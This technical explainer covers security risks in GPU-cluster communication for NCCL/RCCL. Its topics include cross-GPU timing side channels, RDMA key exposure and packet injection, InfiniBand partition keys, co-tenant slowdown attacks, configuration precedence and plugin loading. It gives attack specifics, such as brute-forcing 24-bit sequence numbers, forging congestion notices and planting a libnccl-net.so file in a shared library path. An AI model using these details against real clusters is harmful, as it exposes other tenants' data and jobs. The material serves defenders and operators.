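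*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) measured delays in another GPU's cache. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used two GPUs without NVLink.

| Study | Hardware | Covert channel | What a spy could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
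| Dutta and colleagues | DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs | 3.95 MB/s, 1.3% errors | Which of six programs was running, with 99.91% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | DGX-1 with P100s, Google Cloud machine with V100s | 70.59 kbit/s, 4.78% errors | Which of 18 programs was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78% |
| Song and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada and newer RTX PRO GPUs | 20 bit/s, almost no errors | Length of a language model's answers, and whether it refused |

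An F1 score combines the share of the spy's identifications that are correct with the share of cases the spy catches, and 100% is perfect. Copying a 10 GB model would take about 42 minutes at 3.95 MB/s and about 127 years at 20 bit/s, but even the slowest channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds.

None of the experiments attacked NCCL. The victims in *NVBleed* included neural networks training on several GPUs with PyTorch, which normally uses NCCL to communicate between GPUs. The spy observed the links between the GPUs, so a patch to NCCL wouldn't remove the leak. Encrypting NVLink would hide the data, but the spy could still measure the delays.

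In Dutta and colleagues' attack, the spy had an ordinary account and ran its code on one GPU, but allocated memory on the victim's GPU. It filled part of that GPU's cache with its own data and repeatedly read the data back over NVLink. A read took about 630 clock cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had pushed it out. The spy could identify that program from the pattern of slow reads. For a small neural network, the average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512, so the spy could estimate the layer's size. The researchers used an otherwise idle machine, and other programs would add noise.

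The setting resembles a university server where every user can open every GPU. If the operator gives each container only its own GPUs, the spy can't allocate memory on the victim's GPU, so this attack shouldn't work.

The attack in *NVBleed* requires less detailed knowledge of the cache. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues had already sent 45.5 kbit/s between GPUs by slowing down a shared link, without special permissions. *NVBleed* also uses NVIDIA's performance counters, which on the tested GPUs included other users' traffic. Since 2019, NVIDIA has offered a driver patch to restrict the counters, but timing alone was often enough. With two GPUs on the Google machine, the F1 score for identifying programs was 96.77% from timing and 97.78% with counters added. Jobs on eight GPUs were more complex and harder to recognise, with scores of 73.41% and 85.40%.

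Zhang and colleagues claim that the leak crosses virtual machines in Google's cloud. They rented one machine there with four V100 GPUs and created two virtual machines inside it, with two GPUs each. One virtual machine, the victim, rendered 3D characters with the program Blender, while the other, the spy, read the counters on its own GPU. The spy identified which of 50 characters the victim was rendering with an F1 score of 88.57%, even though the victim's traffic didn't use the link between the two virtual machines. This is good evidence that the hardware leaks across a virtual machine boundary, but the researchers controlled both virtual machines, so it doesn't show that Google ever placed two customers on linked GPUs.

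Restricting the counters inside the victim's virtual machine wouldn't help, since the spy can install an older driver in its own. The provider has to avoid splitting linked GPUs between customers or disable the links between them. Both *NVBleed* and *Spy in the GPU-box* used older machines in which NVLink connects GPUs directly. Zhang and colleagues left switched NVLink for future work, so their scores are little evidence about current servers with NVLink switches, and no evidence about those with properly configured partitions.

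Song and colleagues study a setting closer to a current rental service, where customers may each have one GPU in the same server. The attacker needs only ordinary access to its own GPU and times reads from its own buffer in host memory. When the victim's GPU writes to host memory, the two GPUs compete for the same memory controller and the attacker's reads slow down. The delay depends heavily on how many different memory pages the victim uses. At a constant 4 GB/s, writes spread over a large area added about 80 nanoseconds, while repeated writes to a small area had little effect.

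The attacker could use these delays to estimate how long a language model took to answer, and so how long the answer was. The estimated lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Refusals are often shorter than other answers, and the attacker recognised them with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, against 50% for guessing. But the full attack worked on only about two thirds of new victim processes and requires a model that constantly writes to host memory. A production setup with vLLM, which moved data in bursts, didn't leak measurably.

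GPUs also write to ordinary memory when NCCL uses shared host memory, though Song and colleagues didn't test this case. The signal they measured levelled off once the victim's writes covered about 24 MiB. A pair of ranks that reuses one 4 MB segment may therefore be hard to detect, while a job with many such segments could be easier to detect.

NVLink partitions can't stop this attack because it doesn't use NVLink. Containers and separate accounts didn't stop the underlying signal. Placing the two customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated it, leaving a change of less than one nanosecond in one test. Many two-processor servers allow this, but it limits the server to one customer per controller. Making the victim access the same amount of memory whatever it is doing also reduced the attacker to guessing.

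Giving each customer a whole machine prevents all of these attacks if no NVLink connection leads to another customer's machine. It also removes the risk from shared /dev/shm directories. This usually adds little cost for a large training job, which fills the machine anyway. It costs far more for customers who need only one GPU, and these customers are the most likely to share a server with other customers.

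## RDMA between machines

Customers who rent whole machines don't share memory with other customers, but their jobs usually still share a network. On fast clusters, NCCL sends most traffic between machines by RDMA, over either InfiniBand, which has its own switches and addresses, or RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which carries the same kind of messages over Ethernet. On both, the network card handles the packets without passing them through the operating system's network code, so a host firewall that protects NCCL's TCP ports has no effect on RDMA.

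### Setting up a connection

An RDMA connection links two queue pairs. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) defines a queue pair as an endpoint with a send queue and a receive queue. The program puts requests in the queues, and the network card carries them out. Before the card can use a piece of memory, the program has to register it and receives a remote access key, or rkey. This is a 32-bit number that another machine must include in every request to read or write that memory.

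*reading nccl*, an annotated copy of NVIDIA's code for NCCL 2.14.3, shows how two ranks connect. Suppose rank 1 will send data to rank 2 on another machine:

1. Rank 2 listens on a TCP socket and rank 1 connects to it. In newer versions, both ends check the transports' magic value.
2. Rank 1 creates its queue pairs and registers a small block of memory, called the FIFO, where rank 2 will later leave instructions.
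3. Rank 1 sends a record over TCP with its network address, its queue-pair numbers, and the FIFO's memory address and rkey.
4. Rank 2 creates its own queue pairs, points them at rank 1's and sends back a similar record.
5. Rank 1 completes its side of the connection and sends a short message to confirm that it is ready.

The data then travels by RDMA. When rank 2 is ready to receive, its card writes the address and rkey of a buffer into rank 1's FIFO. Rank 1's card writes the data directly into that buffer. In the toy example, the running total of 4 would arrive in rank 2's memory without rank 2's processor handling any packets.

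NVIDIA's code has changed a lot since 2.14.3, but the basic method is probably the same, because AMD's current guide still describes setup sockets for InfiniBand and short RDMA writes that signal that the sender may continue.

*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes NCCL passing network data through intermediate buffers, as it does within one machine, so an rkey normally doesn't give access to the application's own arrays. An application can avoid the extra copies by registering those arrays, but the rkeys then give direct access to them.

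### Which values act as credentials

A network card accepts an RDMA write only if several values in the packet are correct. The rkey is the only one that resembles a password, but an attacker who can't read the traffic has to find the others too.

| Value | What it does | How an attacker could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Identifies the card | It is public within the network |
| Queue-pair number, 24 bits | Identifies the receiving endpoint | From the setup record or any packet, or by guessing |
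| Packet sequence number, 24 bits | Keeps packets in order | From any packet, or by trying every value |
| Memory address, 64 bits | Gives the place to read or write | From a captured request, or by guessing if memory regions are allocated one after another |
| rkey, 32 bits | Grants access to the memory | From a captured request, or by guessing if the card generates keys predictably |

*MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) shows that a RoCE packet carries the queue-pair and sequence numbers in one header and the memory address, rkey and length in another, all unencrypted by default. Anyone who captures an RDMA write therefore gets the data and everything needed to impersonate the sender.

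The setup record and the data may cross different networks, because NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME selects the interface for the TCP exchange and NCCL_IB_HCA selects the RDMA cards. If the exchange crosses an office network and the data stays on private InfiniBand, an observer on the office network can learn the FIFO's rkey but can't send packets to the cards. NCCL_IB_HCA matches names by prefix, as NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME does, so it can also select a card on a network the administrator meant to avoid.

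An rkey isn't tied to one user or connection. *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) points out that any endpoint with the key can access the memory. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key or an oversized registered region could let one cloud customer read or corrupt another's data.

The request must also arrive through a queue pair in the same protection domain as the memory region. A protection domain is the group of queue pairs and memory regions that a program lets work together. NCCL 2.14.3 uses one protection domain per card in each process, so all of the process's connections through that card share it. A peer that learned the address and rkey meant for another peer could presumably use them over its own connection. InfiniBand offers memory windows that can limit access to a single queue pair.

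### Packet injection

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, showed that attackers both inside the network and on the machines at its edge could inject packets, access memory without permission and disrupt connections. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten vulnerabilities alongside their published code. Six of them make the values in the table easier to guess:

- weak randomness in the rkeys
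- a key generator that begins from the same state each time
- one key generator for all users of a card
- memory regions allocated one after another, which makes their addresses predictable
- queue-pair numbers that go up in order
- a fixed first sequence number for each connection.

At least the last of these seems to apply to NCCL 2.14.3. Its setup record has no field for a first sequence number, so both ends must use one fixed in advance. An attacker would still have to work out how many packets the ranks had sent since the connection was set up.

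ReDMArk's injection tool needed administrator rights. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that packets could also be injected from an ordinary account on the victim's machine, provided the attacker and victim shared a card that wasn't divided into virtual cards. The attack worked because an RDMA packet identifies the receiving queue pair but not the sending one, and because the cards let two users create queue pairs with the same destination. A user on rank 1's machine could therefore send packets that rank 2's card couldn't tell from rank 1's.

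The right numbers were easy to find. The researchers examined 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and two from Broadcom. Every model assigned queue-pair numbers in sequence, starting between 16 and 1,536 after a reboot. A packet with the wrong sequence number doesn't disturb the connection, so an attacker can try all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible values. On a ConnectX-6 Dx card, the improved tool did this in 1.6 seconds.

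NCCL sets up its queue pairs in the way that NeVerMore exploited, exchanging connection details over TCP and then configuring each end manually. But NeVerMore attacked NVMe-oF, a protocol for using disks over a network, which accepts some commands as messages that need no rkey. NCCL transfers data with RDMA writes, so an attacker also needs the right memory address and rkey. A wrong rkey would probably break the connection, and ReDMArk includes an attack that forces queue pairs into an error state. An attacker who can't read the traffic is therefore much more likely to crash an NCCL job than to change its gradients unnoticed.

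A crash can still be expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who operate GPU clusters, found that link faults were their most common failure in 2025. NCCL had no built-in way to move traffic off a failed link, so one fault could stop the whole training run. NVIDIA added an option in NCCL 2.30.3 that recovers from some network faults, but an operator has to turn it on.

### Which attacks carry over to NCCL

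*NeVerMore* includes other attacks besides injection, and they don't all apply equally to NCCL:

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Relevance to NCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject packets from the victim's machine | Ordinary account, same card | Worked on InfiniBand and RoCE, even with IPsec | Probably applies, but a write also needs the rkey |
| Inject packets from another machine | Administrator rights there, no IPsec | Worked once the attacker took over the victim's network address | Same as above |
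| Forge congestion notices | Administrator rights on another machine, no IPsec | Speed fell from 2,713 to 0.04 MB/s on RoCE | Probably applies on RoCE |
| Forge disconnect requests | Ordinary account anywhere on the network | Applications closed their connections | Doesn't apply to the transport in 2.14.3 |
| Use up the machine's RDMA connections | Ordinary account on the same machine | Other programs couldn't open new ones | Applies unless the administrator sets limits |

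A congestion notice tells a sender to slow down because a switch is overloaded. The cards accepted these notices without authentication, so an attacker needed to know only the victim's queue-pair number to forge them. Forged notices made the victim's transfer about 68,000 times slower, but those aimed at a different connection on the same card did not affect it. In an all-reduce, the other ranks would have to wait for the slow one.

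The forged disconnect works against programs that use the RDMA connection manager, a service that sets up connections and signals when they end. NCCL 2.14.3 uses its own TCP exchange instead. An external network plugin might use the connection manager, so operators can't assume that every NCCL installation is safe from this attack.

IPsec, which encrypts traffic between IP addresses, stopped the attacks in which other machines sent forged data packets or congestion notices. It couldn't stop an attacker on the victim's own machine from injecting packets, because the attacker's and victim's packets travelled between the same two addresses and received the same protection. Tests on a pair of ConnectX-6 Dx cards confirmed this. An operator who lets several customers share a machine would need a separate identity for each connection, or at least a separate virtual card for each customer.

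These results are strong evidence about how the protocol works, but weaker evidence about any particular new card. The InfiniBand packet format omits the sender number, so a newer card that uses this format has the same weakness. Whether queue-pair numbers and keys are predictable depends on the card and its firmware, and a manufacturer could have fixed this since 2022.

### What protection costs

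The simplest fix in *NeVerMore* is a firmware update that makes the network card refuse a second queue pair with the same destination. The update might slow connection setup, and a user could learn about other users' connections by testing which destinations the card refuses. Adding the sender's number to every packet would take only four bytes but would require a change to the standard.

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues went further with sRDMA, in which the network card authenticates packets, and can also encrypt them, using a secret key for each connection. In Taranov's comparison, sRDMA adds a 16-byte header to each packet, while IPsec adds 32 bytes. For 10,000 separately protected connections, the keys and counters need 320 KB with IPsec, 260 KB with sRDMA, and about 100 KB if sRDMA derives the keys from one shared key. These sizes matter because a ConnectX-6 has only about 2 MB of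 on-chip memory.

A secure protocol also needs a longer sequence number. At 200 million packets a second, which Taranov gives as the limit of a ConnectX-5, the 24-bit number repeats after

2²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.084 seconds.

An attacker could then record a packet and resend it when its sequence number was reused. sRDMA prevents this by keeping a 64-bit counter at both ends. The prototype ran on the ARM processor of a Broadcom network card, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast sRDMA would run on cards with built-in encryption.

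Application-level encryption works poorly with RDMA. The network card writes data into memory before any software can check it. The CPU must then decrypt the data, which removes much of RDMA's benefit.

Network switches could provide some of the security instead. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which uses programmable switches to check senders and enforce access rules. They report native RDMA speed without changes to cards, operating systems or RDMA libraries. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) uses such switches to encrypt RDMA traffic with AES, so that operators needn't buy expensive cards with built-in encryption. Many clusters don't have the switches that both systems need, and encryption that begins at a switch leaves traffic between the machine and that switch unencrypted.

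### Partition keys on InfiniBand

InfiniBand can divide a network into partitions, much as Ethernet can be split into virtual networks. Each partition has a key, the P_Key, which appears in every packet. A service called the subnet manager gives each port a table of the keys it may use, and network cards drop packets whose key doesn't match. One bit of the key marks the port as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every port in the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members.

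NCCL has two settings for choosing a partition. The older one, NCCL_IB_PKEY, gives a position in the port's partition key table and defaults to 0. The same position can hold different keys on different machines if the subnet manager arranges their tables differently. For example, machine A might have the key 0x8111 at position 1, while machine B has 0x8222 there and 0x8111 at position 2. If a job sets NCCL_IB_PKEY to 1 everywhere, its ranks on A and B end up in different partitions and can't connect.

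NVIDIA added NCCL_IB_PKEY_VALUE in version 2.31 to solve this. A user sets it to 0x8111, and NCCL finds that key's position on each machine. NCCL ignores the membership bit in this search, so it also accepts a key with limited membership. If all the job's machines are limited members, NCCL finds the key on each one but the ranks still can't communicate.

The two settings also handle mistakes differently. According to AMD's guide, the connection fails with a warning if the port's table doesn't contain the requested value. But since an update to version 2.32, NCCL has used position 0 when NCCL_IB_PKEY is set to an invalid position. That position often holds the default partition, which may include every machine on the network, so a typo could put a job's traffic in a partition shared with other customers.

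Both variables only select from the keys that the subnet manager has already given the port. They don't enforce anything, because a user who can change the variable can select another key. If a machine's table contains the keys of two customers, either customer's job may be able to use both partitions, so the administrator has to give each port only the keys its customer needs. Customers should also not be full members of the default partition, because they could reach one another there regardless of their private keys.

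*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard Linux kernel has security hooks for access to partition keys. If users with different partitions must share a machine, an administrator can use these hooks to restrict which processes may select each key. This protection fails if a customer controls the kernel.

NVIDIA describes the subnet manager as a central point of access control that prevents hosts from changing the network as they please. But Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator on one machine could change that machine's InfiniBand address, and that the subnet manager took several seconds to change it back, which was long enough to inject packets. A provider therefore can't rely on addresses alone when customers have administrator rights. The attack didn't change a partition table, so it doesn't show that a machine can join a forbidden partition.

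RoCE has no subnet manager to assign partitions, so operators separate customers with virtual networks and access rules in the Ethernet switches, or in the network cards if the provider controls them. AMD documents NCCL_IB_ADDR_RANGE, which limits the addresses NCCL chooses automatically, but like the partition variables, it affects only the job that sets it. Since the RoCE attacker in *NeVerMore* took the victim's IP address, the switches also need to check that each port sends only from its assigned IP address.

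### One tenant slowing another

A co-tenant can seriously slow a victim's RDMA traffic without forging a packet. A network card keeps details of recently used queue pairs and memory regions in a small on-chip cache. If the co-tenant fills the cache, the card must repeatedly fetch the victim's details from the computer's main memory.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a ConnectX-6 with a 100 Gbit/s link. The victim was sending at 91.5 Gbit/s over four queue pairs when a neighbour opened 100 queue pairs and sent small messages on all of them. The victim's speed fell to 3.3 Gbit/s, although the link was carrying only about 38 Gbit/s in total. At those speeds, sending 10 GB of gradients would take 24 seconds instead of 0.9.

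The neighbour might be an ordinary NCCL job that causes the slowdown unintentionally. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL by default creates two logical channels for each remote GPU and network card, and gives each channel its own queue pairs. A rank exchanging data with 50 remote GPUs through one card would therefore have at least 100 queue pairs. The slowdown could be smaller than in the experiment, because NCCL usually sends larger messages than the neighbour did there.

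In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) showed that one container can slow another's RDMA traffic even when each has its own virtual function, a share of the network card that appears to the container as a separate device. On an NVIDIA BlueField-3, the victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 Gbit/s while the attacker used less than 5 Gbit/s. Latency rose by up to 1,117 times. The attacker needed one container on the victim's machine and one on another machine, and kept to the RDMA protocol throughout.

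Their results also suggest that the card shares bandwidth by queue pair even without an attack. Before the attack, three victims with six, three and one queue pairs got 15.9, 7.96 and 2.66 Gbit/s, or about 2.65 Gbit/s per queue pair. A customer can apparently get a larger share by opening more queue pairs. Under attack, all three victims lost over 90% of their bandwidth.

Limits on bandwidth don't help much, because the attack exhausts other resources. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the victim still lost 87.3% and 88.4% of its speed under two systems designed to share bandwidth fairly. Their own defence, MTRDMA, limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each customer can create. It reduced the loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. It added about 36 microseconds to the creation of each queue pair, or 3.6 milliseconds for a job that needs 100, and had no measurable effect on bandwidth afterwards.

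The limits may be a bigger problem for NCCL than the delay. All customers together must stay below the roughly 50 to 100 queue pairs per port at which the cache on a ConnectX-6 overflows. Ten customers sharing a port equally would get five to ten each, enough for NCCL to reach only a few remote GPUs. MTRDMA may suit many small services on one machine, but a large training job is better off with its own card. The defence also runs inside the customer's process, where the customer can tamper with it, so Wang and colleagues add a coarser limit in the kernel and don't present MTRDMA as a security boundary.

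Customers with separate cards can still affect one another through the switches. A receiver that can't keep up may send Ethernet PAUSE frames, which tell the other end of the link to stop briefly and can also hold up unrelated traffic. Kim and colleagues recorded more than 20,000 of these frames in one attack. The attack in *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this kind of flow control together with congestion control. It needs only a low average rate of traffic, so an operator watching for customers who send too much data could miss it.

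None of these studies measured NCCL, but it uses the same network cards and RDMA functions, so their results probably apply to it too. A slowdown will be hard to trace. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that monitoring systems usually read network counters about once a second, while many collective operations finish within milliseconds and several may share one card.

### What a neighbour can observe

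The card's cache can also leak information. In *Pythia*, an attacker pushes a victim's data out of the card's cache, waits and then requests the same data. A quick reply suggests that the victim has used it in the meantime. The researchers worked out the internal design of the ConnectX-4, a card then common in data centres, to make the attack efficient.

The attack in *Pythia* suits a shared database better than an NCCL job, because the attacker must be able to request the same data as the victim, and an outsider normally has no rkey for NCCL's buffers. NCCL also reuses the same buffers, so knowing that a rank has used one would reveal little about the model. The timing of traffic bursts might reveal when a training step begins or how long it takes, but that would be a different attack from the one *Pythia* tested.

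### GPU-initiated and one-sided operations

Usually, a CPU thread passes RDMA requests to the network card. Since version 2.28, NCCL has also let code on the GPU start RDMA operations, a feature called GPU-Initiated Networking (GIN). According to *NCCL EP* (2026), this avoids the delay of going through the CPU and suits models that choose a GPU separately for each token (a piece of text).

GIN changes little for an outside attacker, because its packets cross the same network and, on InfiniBand and RoCE, carry queue-pair numbers, sequence numbers and rkeys just as ordinary RDMA packets do. An attacker who can capture or inject ordinary RDMA traffic can try the same with GIN. AWS has contributed a version for its own network cards, which use a different protocol, so the attacks in *ReDMArk* and *NeVerMore* may not work there.

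One-sided operations give a peer inside the job more access than ordinary transfers do. In an ordinary transfer, the receiver announces a buffer each time it is ready. With one-sided operations, the application registers an area of its own memory, called a window, and other ranks can write to it without waiting for an announcement. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.30.3* added remote reads started by the GPU. A rank could misuse this feature to copy data out of another rank's window without involving the owner's processor, which would have nothing to log. For now, these reads work only when the GPU controls the network card directly, and they don't work on NVIDIA's older Ampere GPUs.

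Monitoring becomes harder when the GPU controls the network card, because requests don't pass through a CPU thread. Programmers can limit the exposure by putting only the data that peers need in a window. They also need NCCL 2.31.2 or later, which fixes a bug that corrupted data when a program created several windows from one block of memory. The same release lets one rank spread its one-sided traffic over several network cards, so administrators have to put all of them on a protected network.

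## Configuration files, plugins and the diagnostic service

NCCL's settings determine which network cards and interfaces a job uses, so a protected network helps only if those settings select it. Some settings also load extra code into the training process. Since version 2.24, NCCL has opened a diagnostic port by default, and other users of the same machine may be able to reach it.

### Where settings come from

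NCCL and RCCL read settings from environment variables and from configuration files, which contain lines such as `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME==ens1f0`. AMD lists the files that RCCL reads and states that a later file doesn't overwrite a value set by an earlier one. NVIDIA's source code for NCCL follows the same rule and gives environment variables priority over files. The table lists these sources from highest to lowest priority.

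| Source | Read by | Who can normally write it | Whose jobs it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Both | Whoever starts the job or edits its script | That job |
| File named in NCCL_CONF_FILE | Both | The file's owner | Jobs that set this variable |
| ~/.nccl.conf or ~/.rccl.conf, if NCCL_CONF_FILE is unset | NCCL or RCCL | The user | All of that user's jobs |
| /etc/nccl.conf or /etc/rccl.conf | NCCL or RCCL | root | Every job on the machine |
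| /var/run/rccl.conf | RCCL | root, usually through a setup tool | Every RCCL job on the machine |

AMD describes the RCCL files as an addition to NCCL's, without stating which set has priority.

Suppose a user's ~/.rccl.conf sets NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME to eth0, /etc/rccl.conf sets it to ens1f0, and /var/run/rccl.conf sets it to ens2f0 and also sets NCCL_DEBUG to WARN. If the job's environment contains neither variable, RCCL uses eth0 and WARN.

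An administrator's file therefore provides defaults that any user can change. If ens1f0 is on the private network in this example, one line in a configuration file in the user's home directory, perhaps copied from a forum years ago, moves the job's traffic to eth0. To prevent that, the administrator needs a firewall rule or a container with only the right interface.

A line in /etc/nccl.conf can override a choice made in the program's own code. A programmer can choose the network module for a communicator when creating it, but the variable NCCL_NET, which can be set in that file, takes priority in every communicator.

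NCCL 2.23 introduced NCCL_CONF_FILE. Older versions ignore it and read the file in the home directory, so a job that relies on the variable for clean settings may pick up old ones from that file. In RCCL, the variable replaces only the per-user file, so a user who points it at an empty file still gets the settings in /etc/rccl.conf and /var/run/rccl.conf.

File permissions don't always match the table. Clusters often keep home directories on a shared file system, so one per-user file affects that user's jobs on every machine. If a platform runs all its customers' jobs under one service account with one home directory, the file affects every customer's jobs. Linux usually keeps /var/run in memory and clears it at restart, so an administrator investigating a problem afterward may find a different rccl.conf from the one that caused it. A container normally has its own /etc and /var/run, so whoever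 built the image wrote these files, and the host's versions have no effect unless the operator mounts them.

A careless machine-wide change can affect people who don't use the software it was made for. SwitchML's *NCCL Plugin* gives installation instructions for a research system that adds up gradients inside network switches. One step writes four settings to /etc/nccl.conf, including NCCL_IB_DISABLE=1. This turns off RDMA for every job on the machine that doesn't set the variable itself, so other users' gradients would move to TCP sockets, possibly on another network. Two of the four commands also overwrite the file instead of adding to it, which would delete the administrator's existing settings and the line that turns on the feature SwitchML needs. The instructions also mention that users can put the settings in their own scripts instead, which is much safer on a shared machine. NVIDIA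 advises against keeping debugging settings, including NCCL_IB_DISABLE, in production.

NCCL has returned an error for incorrect values of NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME since the release described in NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.24.3*. It still accepts an existing interface that belongs to the wrong network.

### How the library finds plugins

A plugin is a shared library, a file of compiled code that NCCL loads at startup. Cloud providers and hardware makers use plugins to adapt NCCL without changing its source code.

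| Kind | What it does | Variable | Default file in NCCL | Default file in RCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Moves data between machines | NCCL_NET_PLUGIN | libnccl-net.so | librccl-net.so |
| Tuner | Chooses how to carry out each operation | NCCL_TUNER_PLUGIN | libnccl-tuner.so | librccl-tuner.so |
| Profiler | Records what the library does and when | NCCL_PROFILER_PLUGIN | libnccl-profiler.so | librccl-profiler.so |
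| Environment | Supplies settings | NCCL_ENV_PLUGIN | libnccl-env.so | librccl-env.so |

AMD's guide also lists plugins for GPU-initiated networking and for one-sided operations. Their default files keep NVIDIA's naming even in RCCL: libnccl-gin.so and libnccl-rma.so.

If a user sets NCCL_NET_PLUGIN to "foo", NCCL first tries to load a library with that exact name and then libnccl-net-foo.so. If the variable is unset, NCCL tries the default file, and if that doesn't exist, it uses its built-in network code. The other kinds of plugin follow similar rules. The default names matter for security because NCCL looks for them even when nobody has asked for a plugin. Setting a variable to "none" stops the search for that kind of plugin.

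None of the default names includes a directory, so Linux searches the directories in the variable LD_LIBRARY_PATH, then the system's own library directories, and loads the first match. Users of HPC-X, a package of communication software from NVIDIA, can make its network plugin available through LD_LIBRARY_PATH or name it in NCCL_NET_PLUGIN.

Providers rely on the automatic search. In 2026, Google Cloud introduced an environment plugin that applies the settings Google considers best for the machine type, and NCCL 2.28.7 or later loads it automatically. According to AMD, an environment plugin intercepts the library's requests for its settings. It can therefore override every source in the first table, including the job's own variables. A customer whose variable has no effect should check for such a plugin.

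A missing plugin can be as much of a problem as an unwanted one. If an operator relies on a network plugin to keep traffic on a protected network and one container image lacks the file, NCCL falls back to its built-in code and the job runs, perhaps over the wrong network. The operator can prevent this by setting NCCL_NET to the name of the plugin's network, which stops NCCL from falling back to another one.

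One file can contain several plugins. If NCCL finds no separate tuner, it looks for tuner functions inside the network plugin. RCCL also looks there for profiler functions if every profiler the user named fails to load. An administrator who reviews a network plugin should therefore check whether it contains other plugins.

### What a plugin can do, and to whom

A plugin runs inside the training process, so it can read the model's parameters, the training data and any passwords or cloud keys in the environment. It can also change gradients and open network connections. Encrypting the traffic between ranks doesn't restrict a plugin, which can read the data in memory before encryption.

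These powers matter only when the plugin comes from somebody who didn't already have them. A user who loads a plugin into their own job gains nothing, since they already choose what code the job runs. NVIDIA could reasonably reject a vulnerability report about this.

Suppose a research group keeps its software in a shared directory that every member can write to, and every member adds that directory to LD_LIBRARY_PATH. Any member could put a file called libnccl-net.so there, and NCCL would load it into everyone else's jobs. This could easily happen by accident, when one person tests a new build and colleagues' jobs start crashing. A stray colon in a script can also leave an empty entry in LD_LIBRARY_PATH, which makes Linux search the current directory as well. A job that starts in a shared project folder would then load a plugin from that folder.

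Managed training services have a similar problem if they let customers set NCCL's variables and upload files that the training process can read, but don't let them run their own code on the service's machines. A customer could use the plugin variables to make NCCL run an uploaded file as code. Such a service should accept only variables from a fixed list that excludes the plugin settings, NCCL_CONF_FILE and LD_LIBRARY_PATH.

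The consequences are worst when a highly privileged program takes its settings from someone with few privileges. This happened in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. As a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host with administrator rights. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to the toolkit not restricting environment variables before it starts a hook. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could gain full root access to the host.

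The flaw has the number CVE-2025-23266. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies it as an untrusted search path and scores its severity at 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. For operators who couldn't update at once, NVIDIA recommended turning off the affected hook. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw Important instead of Critical, mainly because of what an attacker needs beforehand. GPU clouds let customers run their own containers, which already meets much of that requirement.

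NCCL played no part in this vulnerability. Its plugin search differs in that it runs with the job's privileges, so a bad variable normally gives an attacker control of the job and nothing more. The attacker could gain more if an operator runs the job as root in a weakly isolated container. The toolkit's flaw also affects NCCL users indirectly, because a co-tenant who becomes root on the host can bypass the file permissions, separate namespaces and IMEX channels that protect other customers' memory there.

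### NCCLbpf: checking policies before they run

Most plugin failures are probably ordinary bugs. *NCCLbpf* cites two bug reports from 2026 about the inspector, a profiler plugin supplied by NVIDIA. In one, the plugin used memory after freeing it and could also deadlock, which crashed production training jobs. The other describes a crash during training. A single crash can be expensive on a big cluster. The same paper notes that training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day, though it doesn't attribute those interruptions to plugins.

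NCCLbpf is designed to prevent this kind of crash for code that makes small decisions, such as which algorithm to use for an array of a certain size. It borrows eBPF, a system that Linux uses to run small programs safely inside the kernel:

1. An operator writes a policy in a restricted form of C and compiles it to eBPF instructions.
2. When NCCL loads the policy, a verifier examines every instruction. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program stays within its permitted memory, finishes in bounded time and calls only approved functions.
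3. NCCLbpf translates an accepted program into machine code and runs it each time NCCL asks for a decision.
4. To change the policy, the operator loads a new one while the job is running. If the verifier rejects it, the old policy stays in place.

The verifier takes 1 to 5 milliseconds each time a program is loaded. In a test, it accepted all seven safe programs and rejected all seven unsafe ones, each of which had a different kind of bug, such as an endless loop or a division by zero. One of these bugs, the use of a null pointer, crashed the job when the researchers put it in an ordinary plugin. Seven bugs are a small sample, so confidence in NCCLbpf has to rest mostly on the verifier's design and on long experience with eBPF in Linux.

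In a benchmark on the main processor, a decision takes 80 to 130 nanoseconds longer than in an ordinary plugin. The researchers also ran NCCL 2.29.7 on eight B300 GPUs, where an all-reduce of 128 MiB takes about 394 microseconds, so 130 nanoseconds would add 0.03%. The whole framework added about 1.3 microseconds, or 4%, for very small arrays and had no measurable effect from 4 MiB upwards. This overhead is low enough for most training jobs, but all the GPUs were in one machine, so the results don't cover jobs that span a network.

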